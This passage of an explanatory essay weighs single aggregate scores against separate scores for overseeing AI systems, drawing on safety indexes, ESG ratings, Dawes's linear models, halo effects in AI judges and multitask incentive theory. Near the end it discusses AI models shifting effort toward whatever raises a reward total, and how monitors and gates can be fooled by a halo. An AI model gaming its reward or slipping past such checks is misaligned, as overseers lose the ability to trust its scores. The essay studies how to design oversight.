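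Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. A C+ is compatible with that because good grades elsewhere raise the average. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a D is worth 1, five Bs and a D give

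(5 × 3 + 1) / 6 = 2.67

or a little below a B−. Someone who thinks that a company without a credible plan for controlling such systems should not build them would want a gate there, and would fail every company in the index.

The index covers matters that no test of a model can measure, such as whether employees can safely report a danger. But its grades partly depend on disclosure, so a company that does careful work in private can score worse than one that describes ordinary work well. Experts who already admire or distrust a company may also let that impression influence their grades in all six domains.

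### Why raters disagree

AI safety grades are too new to have a long record of comparisons, but investors have used similar grades for decades. Agencies that issue ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and they often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies and found correlations between their ratings of 0.38 to 0.71. They then sorted 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 shared categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts.

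Scope is the set of categories a rating includes. Measurement is how a rater assesses a category. For example, one rater might count lawsuits over a company's working conditions, while another counts staff turnover. Weights are how much each category counts toward the overall rating.

An invented comparison of two AI safety raters shows how the parts add up. Rater A gives a company 80 for security and 60 for transparency, with equal weights, for a total of 70. Rater B gives it 50 for security, 60 for transparency and 20 for protecting whistleblowers, with weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, for a total of 40. To get from A's total to B's:

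| Change | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A's original rating | 70.0 | |
| Use B's measurement of security | 55.0 | −15.0 |
| Add whistleblowing, with equal weights | 43.3 | −11.7 |
| Use B's weights | 40.0 | −3.3 |

Measurement accounts for 50% of the 30-point gap, scope for 39% and weights for 11%. Making the changes in another order would alter these shares slightly.

Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement among the real ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights. Two agencies that agreed on every weight would therefore still have disagreed about most of the same companies. Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency that gave a company good marks in one category tended to give it good marks in others. The halo effect could explain this pattern, but so could the way agencies organize their work.

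These percentages describe ratings of large companies, mainly in 2014, so the breakdown for AI grades may differ. Still, they suggest caution about the common promise of adjustable weights. AgentAudit lets its users change the weights, and AGTP-TRUST lets recipients apply their own, but neither option helps if the judge misread the log or the score left out something the user cares about.

### Grades for buyers, and a refusal to total

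Grades can help people who have to choose between AI systems. A head teacher choosing a chatbot won't read the fifty pages in OpenAI's system card, and couldn't easily compare them with another company's card, which describes different tests. A public grade also puts pressure on companies, because a newspaper can report that no developer got a B.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives a regulatory reason for a summary measure. The EU's AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after release, and requires a new assessment after a substantial change. Ferrario proposes a profile of separate requirements, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and a "trustworthiness level" that combines them into one signal over time. A tiny drop in accuracy then needn't trigger a full reassessment if the system as a whole still works properly.

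Two of Ferrario's illustrations show how such a summary can go wrong. In one, a hospital system that sorts emergency patients keeps its accuracy through a month of updates, but its explanations become useless to the doctors who have to talk to families. In the other, a vendor sells two face-recognition systems for airports and charges more for the one with a higher "system operational adequacy" index. The officials find that both systems are equally accurate. The expensive one is faster, but passengers have to queue anyway, so the higher index reflects speed the buyer doesn't need. The officials can see this only because they have the separate test results.

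For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defense and aviation, and developed a "health check" for organizations that use AI to build software. It has eight dimensions, each with five levels, which the researchers refuse to combine into a total. The dimensions include how much authority the organization gives its AI, how it checks the AI's work, how far it isolates the AI from critical systems, and how closely people supervise it.

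Their objection is that a higher level isn't always better. They propose that an organization's checks, data controls, isolation and human oversight should match the authority it gives its AI. Too few safeguards are dangerous, and too many waste effort. Suppose one company gives its AI the highest level of authority, 5, and has level 2 for each of those four safeguards. Another gives its AI level 1 authority and has level 3 safeguards. If the remaining dimensions are equal, a sum can't distinguish them:

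5 + (4 × 2) = 13

1 + (4 × 3) = 13

If the first company's AI did not already have full authority, the company could raise its total by giving it more. No set of positive weights would fix this, because more authority would still raise the total whether or not the safeguards could support it.

The same profile can also be adequate for one organization and inadequate for another. Two of the organizations, one developing driver-assistance systems and one planning airline crews, had broadly similar levels on the technical dimensions. The airline planners can observe mistakes in operation and recover from them. The driver-assistance developers are aiming for about one failure in 100 million hours, so the planners' checks would not be enough for them.

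Bosch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether organizations with matching levels have fewer failures, and they extrapolated some of the highest levels because nobody they interviewed had reached them. Two of the researchers had published a five-level ladder in 2025, before the interviews changed their minds. They acknowledge that such ladders have lasted largely because executives find them easier to understand.

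## When separate scores help an overseer and when one number serves better

Bosch and colleagues refused to add up their eight levels because a higher level isn't always better. Adding is much easier to justify when more of every component is better, and psychologists have been testing it in such cases since the 1950s.

### The case for a simple sum

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. Dawes calls a model proper if a statistician fits the weights to past outcomes, and improper if the weights come from somewhere else. The simplest improper model gives every component equal weight. Before adding the components, the analyst decides whether higher is better for each one and puts them all on a common scale, so that an exam marked out of 800 doesn't outweigh a grade average out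 of 4.

One test concerned psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated from 1 to 5 some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ones. An equally weighted sum of exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. The committee's figure is less solid than it looks, because it covers only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. But other studies had similar results:

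| What was predicted | People's judgment | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that a formula gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

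The figures are correlations with the true outcome. On average, random weights with the right sign did at least as well as people. Fitted weights clearly beat equal ones only for the psychiatric diagnoses, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. The grades had 10 measures but only 90 students, too few to estimate ten weights well. Dawes suggests that fitting weights is worthwhile only with at least 15 to 20 cases per component.

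The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same components tend to be highly correlated. Take two uncorrelated components, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y each give double weight to a different component, but their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93.

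Dawes argues that human judgment performs poorly because people, though good at choosing and coding information, are bad at combining it. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings were practically useless for predicting how long the 193 patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when combined by a regression.

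Dawes's case for one number therefore depends on someone measuring the parts first. In his longest example, from 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had the experts rate every bullet on each: how well it stopped someone from firing back, how likely it was to injure seriously, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each effect should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the best total was better at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to injure them, and all parties accepted it.

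### Where the result stops applying

This kind of sum works only if a higher score on each component is always better, or always worse, whatever the other scores are. The authority dimension in Bosch and colleagues' health check doesn't meet this condition, because the right level of authority depends on the safeguards.

The sum also needs one outcome to predict. Dawes thought it reasonable to add up components even when nobody could measure the outcome. His example was students' "professional self-actualization", which would take at least 20 years to observe. Such a sum may still be better than an admissions committee's intuition, but nobody can check how well it predicts the outcome. Most trust scores for AI systems have the same problem.

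Most of Dawes's tests applied a formula to people who had never heard of it, so they couldn't have adapted to it. But measurement can change the outcome even when nobody cheats. His best-known formula predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the result and warns that couples should be asked about their happiness before they start counting, because one woman decided to get a divorce after looking at her totals.

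A score can also correlate highly with requests' true worth and still miss the few that are unauthorized. Suppose 1,000 payment requests vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, except that ten of them, scattered across the range, are unauthorized and worth nothing. A score that measures quality perfectly but ignores authorization would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the requests' true worth, yet it would rate those ten as highly as authorized requests of the same quality. Dawes defends correlation by arguing that most decisions involve picking the best options from a set, as a university does when it has a fixed number of places. The accounts clerk, however, has to refuse the unauthorized requests even if there are only ten in a thousand.

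Equal weights are also a poor choice when someone can easily find out which components are unreliable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had an AI model rate pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the answer people preferred. They also calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. Li and colleagues then made each weight proportional to

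e^(−entropy / 2)

so a rule with one more unit of entropy counts about 61% as much. This beat equal weights on the safety tasks in RewardBench. A wide spread of ratings isn't always noise, since the answers may really differ, and ten rules are not many. But the method produces a single number too, so it is an argument for better weights rather than for showing an overseer all ten scores.

### The cost of more signals

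Every extra signal takes attention. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless tasks, and an overseer is responsible for 200 harmless tasks a day. One monitor produces ten false alarms. With ten monitors whose mistakes are independent, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 80 tasks a day. People who receive mostly false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem that hospitals know as alarm fatigue. To get back to about ten a day, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and making it that cautious would normally mean missing more real failures.

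Several scores also let people choose the convenient one. If two products are equally good and each of ten independent tests is a coin toss between them, either vendor has a 99.9% chance of winning at least one test to advertise. Overseers can be selective too. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had good test results but uneasy expert testers, and it relied on the test results. A total with a formula fixed in advance removes some of this freedom, although such a formula might have left out the testers' concerns.

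Longer lists can also make the individual judgments worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes how a judge given a list of criteria may ignore faults the list leaves out, and how its verdict on one criterion can affect its verdict on another. A longer list gives verdicts more chances to affect each other, because four criteria form six pairs and 20 criteria form 190. Not every pair will interfere, but nobody is likely to check all 190.

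### Do scores with different names measure different things?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed in 1920 that officers' ratings of their men barely distinguished one quality from another. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports that when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the intelligence ratings correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Halo effect*). Intelligence may well help someone lead, but there is little reason to expect it to correlate almost as strongly with physique. Thorndike concluded that raters formed a general impression of each man and let it influence every rating, which is known as the halo effect.

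High correlations alone don't prove a halo, because good qualities can really go together. Suppose a rater's score for each quality is the true quality plus a general impression, and all of these have a variance of 1. If two qualities are unrelated, their scores still have a correlation of

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

because both include the impression. A second rater with no halo at all would also produce 0.5 when rating two qualities whose true correlation is 0.5. The figure is the same, and only outside evidence about the people could show which rater had the problem. Psychologists have long recognized this difficulty, as the title of Bingham's *Halo, Invalid and Valid* (1939) suggests.

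Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two explanations for AI judges. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian students' essays on five skills. A statistical model then estimated the expected score for each skill from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the skill's difficulty. Sunkavalli subtracted this from the actual score and checked whether the differences were correlated across skills, a pattern called residual halo. It would appear if a judge that was unexpectedly generous about an essay's grammar also tended to be unexpectedly generous about its argument.

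The average was 0.264, but judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The same judges' raw correlations were much higher, between 0.48 and 0.79, mostly because students who write well tend to do so in several respects.

It would be natural to ask next whether AI judges have more of a halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it set the Brazilian essays against human ratings of American ones. When the AI judges scored the same American essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

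| | AI judges, median | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The same human ratings also gave different values, from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the human raters alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the AI judges. Residual halo therefore depends heavily on the essays and on which raters the analyst includes. Sunkavalli warns against comparing the figure between studies that differ in either, and regards the question about people as open. A firmer, practical finding is that scoring each skill in a separate request, instead of all five together, cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper judges.

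Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, also used a separate request for each criterion. They had two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated the same summaries. For each source of ratings, they measured how closely the ratings on one criterion agreed with those on another, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

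| Source | Average agreement between criteria |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 |

The crowd workers came close to repeating one overall rating for all four criteria. The AI judges separated the criteria about as well as the experts did, but in a different way. For example, the experts' ratings for consistency and fluency tended to agree (0.43), while Gemma's tended to disagree (−0.42). Some strong links don't show in the averages because positive and negative values partly cancel. The statistic also falls when a rater generally scores one criterion higher than another, even if the summaries rank in the same order on both.

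A score can also be distinct from the others and still be wrong. Both AI judges agreed with the experts about fluency less than chance would predict (−0.38 for Gemma and −0.19 for Qwen). The experts gave 86% of the summaries full marks for fluency, and Gemma matched their rating on only 13%. This may be because the rubric penalized formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. Gemma still ranked the summaries in roughly the right order, so its fluency score was somewhat informative, but an overseer who took it at face value would have thought most of the summaries were badly written.

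Using several judges doesn't guarantee separate evidence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. The language models repeated 96% of the wrong verdicts Jev was most confident about, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the judges' errors were independent. An overseer who asked one of them for a second opinion on such a case would almost always have received the same wrong verdict. The main findings were the same whether the judges marked one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once.

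### What people do with several signals

Even well-separated scores help only if people make better decisions with them. A direct test would give one group of overseers several scores and another group a single total calculated from the same scores, then count how many bad cases each group approved and how many good ones it refused. The test would need to include cases where the total is good despite one serious failure, since separate scores should help most there.

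*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which 157 people were asked to plan a university timetable with a human advisor. In some versions the advisor missed an invalid course, and either the advisor or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Participants rated the advisor, the assistant and the two as a team.

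After a mistake, people trusted the advisor less on several measures and were less willing to use the advisor again. They gave the AI no extra trust for catching the mistake. Whether the AI checked automatically or only when the advisor asked made no significant difference, though with six versions and 157 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The result suggests that people who are shown which part of a system did what won't necessarily give credit accordingly. However, Kim and colleagues didn't compare separate scores with a total, and they measured trust rather than the quality of decisions.

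The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues is closer in one respect, because it did measure decisions. The AI's own doubts put people off right answers more than wrong ones, which is evidence against adding a weak signal to a good one. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had merged the two signals into a single score. Neither experiment settles whether overseers do better with separate scores or a single one. The answer probably depends on how reliable the separate scores are and on whether the overseer can act differently after reading them.

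### Effort moves to whatever earns the reward

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, why measuring one part of a job can damage the rest. In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring. Let the employer pay *a* for an hour's worth of results on the first task and *b* on the second. Moving an hour from the second task to the first changes the worker's pay by

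a − b

and costs the worker nothing. If *a* is larger, all the effort goes to the first task, however small the difference. When nobody can measure the second task, *b* is zero, and any bonus at all for the first will pull effort away from it.

They concluded that an employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a fixed wage, provided the worker is willing to do some of each without a bonus. In their example, paying teachers by their pupils' test results could lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

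The model only partly supports separate scores. Adding a reliable measure of the neglected task lets the employer reward both tasks. Adding five more measures of easily measured work makes matters worse, because each one gives the worker another reason to neglect whatever is still unmeasured. The problem also shrinks if the tasks help each other, as when a teacher's work on reading improves results in history.

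AI models don't get tired, but training makes a similar trade-off when it rewards one kind of behavior more than another. This happened in the medical experiment, where the reward didn't include the physicians' criteria.

### Five questions

This evidence suggests five questions to ask before replacing one score with several, or several with one.

Separate scores help an overseer when the properties fail separately. In Denver, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the policymakers learned little more from seeing both than from seeing one. Counting both also gave harm about two-thirds of the weight in a sum that was meant to be equally weighted. Stopping power varied separately and needed its own score. The correlation between scores is only a first check, though. It may be high because the same impression affected every rating,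 or because separate failures are real but rare, like the ten unauthorized requests in a thousand. An overseer can learn more from cases where someone has independently established that one property failed.

Even properties that fail separately may not need separate scores, so it also matters whether the failures call for different actions. Suppose an alarm has two equally likely causes, each with its own repair costing £100. With one undivided alarm, the overseer tries one repair and half the time has to pay for the other as well, which costs £150 on average. If a second signal identifies the right cause with probability *q*, the average cost is

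100 + 100(1 − q)

A perfect signal saves £50, one that is right 70% of the time saves £20, and one that is right half the time saves nothing. If one repair fixes both causes, even a perfect signal saves nothing, and the overseer is better off with a single good estimate of whether anything is wrong. An admissions committee is usually in this position, because it will reject a weak applicant whether the weakness is in grades or exam results.

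The value of *q* also depends on whether each property can be measured well alone. In one test that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging answers was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics. In another, on legal work, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 when judges compared two pieces of work. Dawes found that separate measures beat overall judgment, but his components were known to be relevant to an outcome that someone later recorded, such as grades. The legal test also varied two things at once, because the judges using rubrics scored each document on its own while the others compared documents. It is safest for a developer to test separate scores against an overall judgment before relying on them. The SMORM experiments showed that the result can depend on how many detailed ratings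 the developer has.

A measure that passes this test may stop working once someone has a reason to optimize against it. If nobody does, as with a forecast of rain, one number can stay accurate for years. If an AI model, a vendor or an applicant gains from a higher total, Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will move toward the components that raise the total most easily. Publishing the components doesn't prevent this, and it shows everyone which ones to work on. Separate measurements are most useful here if some of them stay out of the reward, so that an overseer can see what the optimization has damaged. Those measurements need protection too, because a developer who repeatedly chooses the model with the best results on a private test is also optimizing against that test.

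Finally, the choice depends on whether one failure should be decisive. Dawes compares an applicant who has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. He assumes that most people would let the better exam score make up for some of the difference in grades, and a sum does that well. But nobody would let good spelling make up for a lack of permission to spend the company's money, so a gate is better there.

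A gate should come last among these decisions because it relies so heavily on one measurement being accurate. Suppose an AI judge reads the design department's email and scores all four properties together. The evidence supports an authorization score of 0.20, but the email is accurate, polite and plainly well meant, and this general impression raises the score by 0.35 to 0.55, enough to pass a gate set at 0.50. The email's good qualities have compensated for its lack of permission, which the separate authorization score was meant to prevent. Asking about authorization in a separate request would probably reduce this halo effect. Checking the sender's name against the list of people who may order payments would avoid it, because that check doesn't depend on how the email reads.
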